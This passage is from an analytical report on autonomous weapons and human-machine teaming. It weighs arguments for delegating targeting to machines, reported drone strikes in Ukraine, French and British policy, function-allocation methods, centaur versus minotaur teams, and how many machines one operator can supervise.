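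The remaining premise, that activation is already the human decision, has a respectable precedent in artillery, since a gunner also decides before the shell lands, but the precedent does not show how much the decision covers. The Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, describing a test of drones that hunted without a link, told New Scientist that they would destroy everything they found in a given zone. A commander who activates such a drone has chosen a zone but has not considered the legally protected people who may be in it, such as wounded or surrendering soldiers.

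Software that keeps learning makes the difficulty worse. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that testers certify a weapon at one point in time, and the certification becomes less reliable as the weapon adapts to new data, some of which the enemy may have manipulated. Supporters of delegation can reply that most AI systems do not learn after deployment, and that a commander can restrict the weapon to a small area for a short time.

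The reply deals with learning but only partly with the zone, because a drone may search for half an hour and the scene can change while it does. The commander's decision covers the attack only if the commander could have described, at activation, what the machine would encounter. A force could test this premise by having commanders write down that description each time and comparing it with what the machine struck; regular mismatches would refute it.

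### The case for teaming

In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) make the case for teaming to British and American policymakers. They define teaming by a feedback loop in which the person's control limits what the machine does, and the machine's output changes what the person decides. Artillery has no such loop, because a gun produces no information of its own for the crew to consider. Their argument has four premises, counting the assumptions it needs.

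1. People and machines fail in different ways.
2. They can split the work without losing the speed that the fight demands.
3. The person has the time, information and authority to change the outcome.
4. The pair therefore does better than either would alone.

Kaushal and colleagues argue that people and machines fail in different ways, since people are better at tasks that depend on context, and machines at tasks that need speed, precision, repetition or large volumes of data. But these strengths are only useful here if the person catches the machine's mistakes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If a reviewer catches 80 of the wrong ones, the force still attacks the other 20. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the 900 valid targets, the force gives up 45 of them.

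The share of proposals that end in a wrong attack is *m*(1 − *c*), where *m* is the machine's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. The reviewer's accuracy on cases the machine gets right affects only the number of valid targets lost. A very good analyst could therefore add almost no safety if the analyst and the software relied on the same outdated file. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that something like this reportedly happened before the American strike on the Iranian school, when an algorithm identified the target and human oversight missed the error. The obvious remedy is to give the reviewer a separate source, such as a fresh image. If reviewers with a separate source still missed errors planted as a test, that would be evidence against the premise that humans and machines fail in different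 ways.

Splitting the work takes time, because every handover adds a delay and the person is usually the slower member. Supporters of teaming can reply that the person's part doesn't have to come when time is short. Lipa chose the target first and let the drone do the fast part afterwards. Kaushal and colleagues add that machines can take over routine processing, which leaves people more attention for harder questions, so the pair may be faster overall even though one member is slow. But an earlier decision rests on older information, which is also the weakness of the commander's prior decision under full delegation. Trials that timed the whole sequence with and without the person would show whether the split slows it down. If the delay made the pair lose fights that the machine alone won, the premise would fail for those fights.

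The requirement for time, information and authority is the most vulnerable of the four. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to six intelligence officers, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and added nothing but "a stamp of approval". Sources also said an internal assessment had found that about one identification in ten was wrong. Israel disputes this account. It says Lavender is a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and that a person's inclusion in it did not by itself establish that they were a lawful target.

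If the testimony is accurate, the pressure to keep checks short is easy to see. Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Supporters of teaming may rightly say that a team making 20-second checks would be badly run, but they still have to show that armies at war will keep the longer check when they want more targets. It would help to measure the time spent on each decision, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often a refusal stops an attack. Experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, are relevant to the second measure.

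Even if the other premises hold, they do not quite establish that a human-machine pair performs better than either alone. The pair might do better than the person but worse than the machine, because a human reviewer can overrule correct choices as well as wrong ones. Only a trial comparing people alone, machines alone and pairs on the same cases and under the same time limit could settle the question. Kaushal and colleagues drew on three expert workshops and existing literature to assert that pairs do better, but they report no such trial. If the machine alone did best, the case for teaming would have to rest on law and responsibility instead of performance.

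They also say that teaming may lead to greater autonomy, since crews can use it to develop and test the machines. An army that adopts teaming as an alternative to full delegation could therefore end up preparing for full delegation.

### Four situations

The strongest case for delegation is a ship under missile attack. A radar at a height of *h*₁ metres can see a missile flying at *h*₂ metres out to about 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, beyond which the Earth's curve hides it. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, that is about 28 kilometres. If the missile and the ship's interceptor both fly at 900 metres per second, and the crew wants to stop the missile at least 5 kilometres away, the missile covers the intervening 23 kilometres in about 26 seconds. The interceptor needs about 6 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, which leaves about 20 seconds to detect, classify and fire. If eight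 missiles arrive together and an officer approves each shot in turn, the officer has about 2.5 seconds per missile.

An aircraft that sees over the horizon would give the crew more time, but without one they cannot realistically approve each shot. The machine's task is also relatively easy, since few civilian objects fly low and fast towards a warship, and even Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean and structured airspace. The captain's decision to start the automatic mode is recent, covers a known patch of sea and can be reversed by switching the system off. Teaming is still useful for preparing before the raid, such as by marking airliners and friendly aircraft, and for deciding when to start and stop the automatic mode, but it has little to offer within the 20 seconds.

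Submarine hunts are limited more by communication than by time. A search can last for days, but radio barely penetrates seawater and sound carries little data. An uncrewed vehicle could listen for weeks, surface to report a contact and leave the decision to an aircrew or a ship's crew. The submarine may escape in the meantime. In peacetime or a crisis, that risk is clearly worth taking, because sinking the wrong submarine could kill more than a hundred people and start a war. In wartime, and in deep water that friendly submarines avoid, a commander has a fairly strong case for letting the weapon select its own target, as with the CAPTOR mine. The torpedo's final run can be automatic in either case.

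The case for full delegation looks weakest in the search of an inhabited town. The machine would have to tell fighters from residents, who move, hide and may carry weapons, and no commander could describe beforehand what was behind each door. Maintaining a communications link with the machine is less of a problem because soldiers are nearby. A soldier entering a room may have only a second to react, but part of that urgency comes from the danger to the soldier. A robot that goes in first can hold its fire, show the squad what it sees and, if necessary, be lost.

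Ukraine has shown that an army can keep its soldiers out of an assault without letting machines choose the targets. The Decoder reports that Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the defenders surrendered. CSIS notes that people remotely controlled the ground robots in a comparable operation in December 2024. Teaming is the better choice in a town, provided the squad has time to look at the robot's pictures. If the squad is hurried, it may do no better than it would without the robot.

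Delegating guidance is easiest to confuse with delegating the choice of target when a drone is jammed in its last kilometre. CSIS puts the average range of Ukrainian target-recognition software in combat at one kilometre, so the pilot can often confirm the target just before the link fails. The software then guides the drone to the target the pilot chose, despite the jamming. At 100 kilometres per hour, this takes 36 seconds. A civilian may walk into the blast area in that time, and nobody can then call off the attack. A shell cannot be called off after firing either, and the drone pilot has at least seen the target recently.

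A drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target is a harder case. It can return, land, or search by itself. The first premise of the argument for delegation is then true, since there is no link, but this doesn't show that the drone should attack. The sensible default depends on the place. Over a trench line that both armies have occupied for months, a search limited to armoured vehicles may be defensible. Over a village, the drone would face the same problems as in the town search, but without the squad.

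### Positions in between

The position of the French military-robotics researcher Gérard de Boisboissel fits these results fairly well. He would accept lethal autonomous weapons against saturation attacks, in air or submarine combat and in areas closed to all human presence, provided that their use is limited in time and space and operators keep control. He calls such weapons "semi-autonomous" because an officer decides whether to delegate activation of the firing mode. The Pentagon uses the same word for a weapon whose target a person has already selected. A machine that picks its own targets inside a closed zone could therefore be semi-autonomous in de Boisboissel's sense and autonomous in the American one.

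The limits resolve much of the concern about what the commander has decided, but they don't settle who checks that a closed area is really empty. The operator also can no longer control the system once jamming cuts the link.

French policy debate separates SALA, fully autonomous lethal weapons, from SALIA, lethal weapons that integrate some autonomy. The deputies Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde defined SALA strictly in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020). Under their definition, a SALA chooses and engages a target alone in a changing environment, and people can regain control of it only by physically destroying it. The deputies said that no existing weapon met this definition. They classed Israel's Iron Dome and the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun as automated systems designed for a single type of threat.

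The deputies also doubted that armies would want a SALA. They held that a commander must be able to give a machine new orders or cancel old ones at any moment, and may delegate part of a mission but never the decision to fire. This was a reasonable expectation in 2020, but it overlooked jamming. If the enemy has already cut the link, a force loses little by fielding a drone that it cannot recall. A designer can meet the last part of the definition by leaving off the antenna. But the deputies understood full autonomy as a system's ability to set its own rules, so a government could still deny that a drone with a fixed list of target types is a SALA.

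The French distinction also groups together weapons that differ in who chooses the target. A Bumblebee that follows its pilot's choice of target is a SALIA, and so, apparently, is a weapon that chooses its own targets but has a working off-switch. The off-switch matters a great deal when someone is watching, but knowing who chose the target is more useful for deciding what to delegate.

### Reports of attacks without a link

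Two reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that both sides in Ukraine had gone beyond guidance. On June 10, New Scientist published Kokhanovskyy's account of a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters in what the developer called "Terminator mode" flew to an area, searched it with onboard AI and attacked what they found, with no connection to their operators. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found, in Kokhanovskyy's summary, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

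The evidence is weak. Kokhanovskyy heads the drone maker Aero Center and has a commercial interest in the technology. Nobody has released video of the attacks, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The inspection found dead soldiers and a destroyed vehicle in one of the most heavily contested parts of the front, where other weapons could have hit them. According to 24tv.ua, the experiment was not repeated because Ukrainian rules effectively forbid AI from making the final decision to strike. The account is plausible because the components existed at the time, but it can't be used to judge how well the machines selected targets.

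The New York Times published the better-documented case in August. On July 6, Russian Molniya drones killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons to believe the drones flew without operators. They carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the roughly six in the group transmitted radio signals. Investigators found unencrypted Nvidia minicomputers inside, so experts could examine the stored terrain images and the code specifying what the drones should recognise. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

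This is strong evidence that no pilot was steering, but the findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza, Tom's Hardware and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) all rely on the same investigation, so they do not independently confirm its findings.

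It is also less clear that the machine chose the target. Operators sent the drone to a petrol station, and the software is believed to have picked an aim point there, such as a propane tank. Cole and Wilkinson overstate the case when they describe a weapon with no human involvement, because a person chose the station. Similarly, the CBU-105's munitions pick individual vehicles within a group that a person has selected. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so the deaths did not result from a wrong choice of aim point. The attack is primarily evidence of poor navigation and of a human decision to strike a petrol station in a city, and only secondarily of how well software selects targets.

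There is other evidence of the practice, but it doesn't show how common it is. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. CSIS had earlier found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. That finding now seems out of date for trials, but it may still be true of most daily combat.

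### The British and NATO debate

Britain's official position is that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that the defence ministry began reviewing its rules in February 2026 because it considered them out of date. An Italian technology site is a weak source on British policy, but the claim is credible given Carns's remarks in May, when he spoke of exceptional cases and insisted that the position was compatible with existing policy.

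That may be true, because "context-appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. It could cover a captain who switches on a ship's automatic defences, and a minister could stretch it to cover drones that hunt vehicles behind enemy lines. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), also drawing on the Financial Times, reports that British officials were considering a larger change, lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. It adds that other NATO countries were debating similar relaxations, but names none of them and cites no decision by the alliance.

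Britain has meanwhile invested in both approaches. In January 2026, the ministry chose 26 companies to develop decision-support software under Asgard, a programme to help soldiers find and strike targets faster. Cole and Wilkinson report that the country's new defence investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use such systems. Tests that compared crews, machines and human-machine pairs on the same targets would also give ministers a better basis for deciding whether to reduce or keep the human role than a prediction about what adversaries will do.

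## Dividing tasks between people and machines

A trial that compares a human-machine pair with a person or a machine alone tests only the division of work that the pair uses. If the work is divided badly, the pair could perform worse than either member alone. Engineers call dividing the work "function allocation", and they have argued about how to do it since 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control.

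### Lists, levels and stages

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the eleven statements from Fitts's report on what people and machines each do better. According to the list, people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines surpassed people at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies a simple rule that each function should go to whichever side does it better. Later writers nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

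The method is quick and often gives sensible answers, such as having a machine watch the radar all night and a person judge whether a strike would kill too many civilians. According to *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), designers traditionally divided work between people and robots in much this way, giving robots the repetitive, precise or dangerous jobs.

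The list is now out of date, however. Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and software now perceives patterns, recalls facts and reasons inductively better than people in many tasks. People still do better mainly at improvisation and judgement, and the gap is narrowing there too. The list also compares only performance, so it cannot help decide who should answer for a decision. Fitts came to think poorly of it and in 1962 called the attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading".

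De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory. They argue that engineers mostly automate what machines do better, and that no later method describes this so simply. That seems right, but they also hold that the theory is meant to explain allocations engineers have already made. An army buying an armed robot needs help deciding how to divide the tasks in the first place.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, turned the question from which side should do a task to how much of it a computer should do. They were studying underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance, and they described ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, published the shorter version that most writers now use:

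1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
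10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The sentry gun that waits for a guard's permission works at level 5, or at level 7 or above on its automatic setting. The step from level 5 to level 6 is the most important one for weapons because it changes what the gun does when the guard doesn't respond. If the guard is asleep or the cable to the guard's screen is cut, a level 5 gun holds its fire, while a level 6 gun shoots.

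But one number cannot describe a machine whose autonomy differs from function to function. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and set a level of autonomy for each. A targeting platform such as Maven would score high on the first two and perhaps 3 or 4 on the decision. A designer chooses the levels by considering first the effects on the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, then the machine's reliability and the consequences of a mistake.

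This is a clear improvement, but the four settings are not fully independent. A high level of automation in the first stage limits an officer's freedom in the third, because the officer can choose only among the objects the software detected.

### How automation changes the person's job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to dividing tasks between people and machines because it assumes that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it, so designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

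Suppose a soldier flies a small drone by hand and looks for people in the video. If software takes over both tasks, the soldier still has to decide what to do about the people it finds, and also has three new tasks. The soldier must judge which alerts to believe, notice when the software is silent because it has failed rather than because no one is there, and be ready to fly the drone after weeks without practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a similar point about industrial plants, where automation could add to the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove. The operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, which are usually the hardest part of the job.

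Fitts's report anticipated much of this. It urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and it predicted that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot would lose some manual flying skill. It recommended giving people active roles to keep them alert. Parasuraman and colleagues also accepted that automation changes what people do and creates new demands for coordination.

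The objection is therefore sound, and most of its targets had already conceded part of it, but it is less convincing as a reason to drop function allocation. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of cooperation give no explicit answer on whether to automate a function, and the designer of a robot's trigger needs one. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) takes a middle course, in which designers still allocate functions but compare several possible divisions, taking ethics and cooperation into account.

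### Who can support whom

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer a more practical answer to how people and machines can work together. They list the subtasks, as the older methods do, and the knowledge, skills and resources that each one requires. For each subtask, they then name a possible performer and ask how well that performer could do it alone and how each other team member could help.

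They record the answers as colours. For the performer, green means able to do the task, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means none. For a supporter, red means unable to help, orange means the performer cannot manage without the help, yellow means the help makes the result more reliable, and green means it makes the work more efficient. They then repeat the exercise with a different performer. A drone that recognises vehicles fairly well would be yellow at identification, and a soldier who can check its pictures would be a yellow supporter, whereas Fitts's method would give the job to only one of them.

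Johnson and colleagues distinguish *hard* dependencies, where a performer cannot do without help, from *soft* ones, where help only improves the result. They suspect that soft dependencies, such as a warning or a remark that one is running late, separate great teams from good ones. Each form of support also creates new needs. A guide dog makes up for a blind person's lack of sight, but the person must then be able to tell the dog where to go. In general, each member must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability.

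They illustrate the method with the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries competed at three disaster-response tasks. The competition had no enemy, so it provides little evidence about support that an enemy is trying to disrupt.

The method is also laborious. A team of two soldiers, two drones and a ground robot has five possible performers, each with four possible supporters. For seven tasks that makes 175 assessments, or 350 if the designer repeats them for a jammed link. More importantly, the colours show what each team member is able to do, but not what it is permitted to do. A robot could be rated green for firing without being permitted to decide to fire. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) separates the two by treating control that shifts during a task differently from limits on authority that are built into the team's structure.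 An army using the colour table would need to add a column for authority and fill it in first.

### Fixed and shifting divisions

A force can divide tasks between people and machines before a mission and keep to that division throughout. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) describes a typical arrangement, in which people are responsible for the mission and the high-level decisions while autonomous systems perform the tasks they are given. Soldiers can learn a fixed division in training, and investigators can establish afterwards who was supposed to do what. But it cannot adapt when an operator is wounded, a camera fogs up or a quiet road fills with refugees.

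In a shifting division, the machine gains or loses authority as conditions change. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of a team that works this way. The "co-learning" is the exchange of feedback through which the person and the AI each become more competent. The model tracks six quantities over time: human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness, trust, the person's mental workload and the AI's authority. Authority *U* changes at the rate

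d*U*/d*t* = *k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*

where *T* is the person's trust in the AI, *S* is their shared awareness, *σ* is the uncertainty of the surroundings, and the three *k*s set how strongly each one counts. Trust and shared awareness raise the AI's authority and uncertainty lowers it.

Maathuis and Cools ran the model on an imaginary cyberattack against an air defence network in a coastal city, where the disruption could cut off hospital data links. A person and an AI had an hour to judge whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate. Trust, competence and the AI's authority all rose for the first 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the AI's authority, which fell abruptly. The proportionality score was positive for only 44% of the hour, so the team would have had to delay, replan or abandon the attack.

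The simulation involved no people or AI systems, and Maathuis and Cools chose the numbers, so it illustrates a mechanism and cannot show that real teams behave this way. With their starting values (*T* = 0.40, *S* = 0.25, *σ* = 0.35, and weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25), authority begins to rise at a rate of 0.18. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the other quantities seem to, then the rate at maximum uncertainty is still 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25, or about 0.02. The AI would still slowly gain authority in a situation that nobody understood. The weights are adjustable, but the example shows that a formula can include a penalty for uncertainty that is too small to stop the AI from gaining authority.

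Trust is also an awkward basis for assigning authority, and in the simulation it fell too late. A force could instead tie authority to conditions it can observe directly, such as the state of the radio link, the age of the last picture, or the presence of unidentified people.

The model also has a safety rule that, when the person is overloaded, reduces the AI's authority and slows the flow of new tasks. This is sensible in a planning cell, but in a firefight the enemy sets the pace, and taking work away from the machine could leave an overloaded soldier with even more to do. The rule is better suited to decisions about force, which can often wait, than to flying a drone.

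### Who may start a transfer, and what the receiver must know

A person can order a transfer of authority, a machine can request or make one, or a preset condition can trigger one. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) examines transfers that people start and looks for behavioural signals that accompany them. If such signals proved reliable under stress, a drone could offer to take over part of a search before a tired operator asked, and the operator could accept or decline.

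For weapons, the machine, a preset condition or any soldier who sees a danger should be able to reduce the machine's authority, but only a designated person should be able to increase it. This agrees fairly well with *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, in which people lead most control and coordination functions but the robot leads some safety functions, such as entering a safe mode.

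When a machine's authority is reduced, a person may not take it over. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier robot, designed by Fong, that asked its operator questions such as whether it could drive through an obstacle, and decided for itself if no answer came in time. That default works well for steering round rocks but would be terrible for firing. A weapon should treat the lack of a timely answer as a refusal and stay in a safe state until somebody accepts control. A ground robot can stop and lock its gun, and a drone can circle or fly home. A ship's defences have no such safe state while missiles are approaching, so the captain has to decide before the raid what they will do if nobody answers.

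The person who takes over also needs to know what has just happened. Fitts's report held that nobody could decide intelligently in an emergency without understanding the traffic picture at that moment and shortly before. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish list six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed: the person's freedom of choice, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do.

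A soldier taking over a robot's gun would need to know where friendly troops are, what the robot has been tracking and when its sensors last had a clear view, why it is handing over control, what it will do next if left alone, and how much time is left to decide. Twenty seconds of recorded video would probably help more than a red box around a suspect on the live picture, since the recording might show the suspect carrying a child indoors.

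A person who hands a task to a machine has to supply the relevant knowledge in advance. Boardman and McNeish note that prior control may be the only feasible kind when communications are jammed or reactions must be very fast. Commanders then set limits on time, area and behaviour, and specify how the machine should respond to particular events and when it should abort. Hepworth and colleagues describe a commander who does this with a ground robot, sending it into danger to save a soldier's life without steering it continuously. Such limits work well for a rescue but are much harder to write for an attack.

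### A platoon approaches a farm

Suppose an infantry platoon is 400 metres from a farmhouse and a barn. Intelligence reports an enemy machine-gun team there, and the family who own the farm may still be there too. The platoon has two unarmed reconnaissance drones and a ground robot with a machine gun. The platoon is not yet under fire. In the jammed case, all radio links to the machines have failed, but the soldiers can still see the front of the house.

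| Task | Good link | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | **Both.** The machines steer themselves, and an operator helps when the ground robot cannot tell whether a ditch is passable. | **Machine.** No operator can help. The drones follow a preset route home, and the ground robot stops, because a stationary robot is unlikely to hurt anyone. |
| Search | **Both.** The platoon leader decides which buildings matter most, and the drones cover them faster and more safely than soldiers could. | **Machine.** The drones finish a pattern that the leader set earlier and return at a fixed time. They are unarmed, so a poor search costs information and harms nobody directly. |
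| Detection | **Both.** Software can watch two video feeds without tiring, and an operator checks the footage for people it has missed. | **Both.** The drones record and flag what they see, but their alerts arrive only when they land, so soldiers also watch the farm. |
| Identification | **Both.** Software suggests what an object is. A soldier decides whether a person is a fighter and can send a drone round for a second view. | **Person.** Soldiers use binoculars and any recordings that have come back. They cannot ask for another view, so they treat doubtful cases as civilians. |
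| Judgement of civilian harm | **Person.** Software can count the people in view and estimate what bullets would penetrate, but the leader has to weigh the harm against the military gain. | **Person.** The leader has older information and should assume that the family is inside unless someone saw them leave. |
| Firing | **Both.** A soldier approves each target and the robot aims, which spares the soldier from exposure to return fire. | **Person.** The robot's gun locks when the link fails. Soldiers may fire their own weapons at targets they can see. |
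| Damage assessment | **Both.** A drone films the position, and a soldier looks for wounded or surrendering people before anyone fires again. | **Person.** Soldiers have to observe or approach, because a drone's film would arrive too late to stop a second burst. |

When the link is lost, the machines therefore take over navigation and search, because they are at the farm and most of their mistakes can be repaired. The soldiers take over identification, firing and damage assessment, because they can still notice something nobody planned for, even though they see less than before.

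A supporter of delegation would object first to the cell in which the gun is locked. Locking the gun gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, and it may force soldiers to do with rifles what the robot could have done without risking anybody. The platoon can reduce these drawbacks by running a fibre-optic cable to the robot, which keeps the robot in the first column, or by waiting, since the platoon is not under fire.

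If a soldier had approved an attack on a gun position just before the link failed, a compromise would let the robot finish it, as a drone does in its last kilometre. The approval would have to expire quickly, because people move. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 50-metre farmyard in about 36 seconds, so a two-minute-old picture is poor evidence of who is beside the gun. A limit of a few seconds seems defensible here, though the platoon's orders might well be stricter.

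The table also leaves out staffing. In the first column, people have to watch the video, answer the ground robot's questions and approve targets, possibly all within the same minute, so one operator may not be able to supervise all three machines.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

In the farm example, people direct and machines assist. The best-known image of this arrangement is the "centaur", a human head on an animal's body, which comes from Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst. He expects such teams to outperform people and machines fighting separately in most cases, for much the same reasons that Kaushal and colleagues give. One of his examples is C-RAM, a radar-guided gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can engage targets by itself, but American doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

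Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse arrangement to become common, with the machine doing the thinking and people doing the physical work. They name it after the minotaur of Greek myth, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

1. AI is already better at many of the mental tasks of war than robots are at the physical ones, and it is improving faster.
2. Armies will therefore find it easier to replace people who direct than people who carry, load, repair and climb.
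3. Soldiers who receive good advice from a machine will come to treat it as an order, because fighting is fast and ignoring the advice may get somebody killed.
4. Teams that work this way will defeat centaurs, so armies will have strong military and ethical reasons to adopt them.

In civilian work, software directs Amazon warehouse workers to the items they must fetch and assigns routes to lorry drivers. The warehouse workers cannot easily overrule the software, because it assigns goods to wherever retrieval will be quickest and only the system has a record of where everything is. In an army, soldiers might haul and load a gun that software aims, or a squad might wear headsets that mark threats and suggest the next move.

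The claim about thinking looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2023. AI agents now do research mathematics and long programming projects, and Maven has helped to plan an air campaign. But a military plan is harder to check than code or a proof, because a commander may not learn for days whether it was sound. The enemy is also trying to mislead the planner throughout. Sparrow and Henschke admit that AI commanders would need far more accurate simulations of weapons, units and terrain. That obstacle is shrinking, so it would be unwise to base doctrine on it lasting.

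The claim about bodies needs more qualification. Sparrow and Henschke are probably still right about loading ammunition, repairing engines and clearing a cluttered building. But a machine doesn't need hands to carry a gun or a bomb up to a trench, and in Ukraine's robot assaults, machines have already taken over this job, one of the most dangerous physical jobs in war. When people steer such robots remotely, the machines are the body and the people are the head, as in a centaur. Armies may end up using both arrangements, with robots making the assault and soldiers behind the line doing the lifting and repairs.

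A machine can advise a commander without taking command. A general's staff does most of the thinking for a campaign, but the general still commands because he or she sets the aim and can reject the plan. Sparrow and Henschke can answer that this authority is only nominal if nobody ever uses it. They suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur because its operator is unlikely to contradict it. The dispute then depends on how often people overrule machines and whether they do so in the right cases, both of which experiments can measure.

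The prediction that minotaurs will win also depends on the machine continuing to receive data. An AI that directs a platoon using data from drones and satellites loses most of its advantage when the enemy jams the links. Soldiers who have followed its instructions for months may also have lost the habit of deciding for themselves, much as Fitts expected of pilots who relied on the autopilot. A computer that the platoon carries would keep working, but it would have little more information than the soldiers have.

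Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn and depends on where one draws the boundary. An AI squad leader might answer to a human officer, which would make the squad a minotaur inside a centaur, though the soldiers would still take orders from a machine. One moral objection to their position is that a machine cannot respect the people it sends into danger. Another is that its power over them would be arbitrary because it cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons. They reply that human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes and sometimes cannot justify an order to those who must carry it out. They still think it is wrong in some way to let machines send people to their deaths, and they add that anyone who forbids machines to command people will struggle to explain why machines may kill people.

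At the farm, an outside observer might find it hard to see the difference. Suppose software recommends that the platoon search the barn before the house. The software is an adviser if the leader knows the reason for the recommendation, has other information to compare it with, and can choose the house without being punished. If the leader has only the software's map and must explain every departure from it, the platoon is close to being a minotaur, even though a soldier still approves every shot.

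## Supervising several machines in combat

Whether one soldier can supervise two drones and a ground robot depends on how often each machine needs help and how long the help takes. At the tactical level, supervising a machine means giving it goals, following its progress and stepping in when something goes wrong, while the machine handles its own movement. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, contrast this with manual control, in which the operator flies or drives the vehicle and has little attention left for planning. A person can normally steer only one drone by joystick but may be able to supervise several, because each needs attention only some of the time.

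The supervisor's attention is the main limit on how many machines one person can control. People can switch quickly between difficult problems but solve only one at a time, so when two machines need a decision at once, one has to wait. A supervisor who is overloaded, or bored on a quiet night, may also fail to notice that a machine is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, at various levels of autonomy.

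### The fan-out estimate

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can run effectively the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built their estimate from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a machine goes on working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. *Interaction time*, which they treat more broadly as effort, is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. One machine therefore takes up this share of the operator's time:

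interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

The fan-out is one divided by that share, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a reconnaissance drone can fly for 120 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 20 seconds. The fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7. The operator spends 20 seconds on each drone in turn and gets back to the first just as its 120 seconds run out. At any moment, the operator is helping one drone while the other six fly unattended.

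This schedule leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. With five drones, the operator in the example is busy for 100 of every 140 seconds, or 71%, so four would be more sensible even if nothing went wrong.

Cummings and Mitchell also added *waiting time*, during which a machine needs help but isn't getting it:

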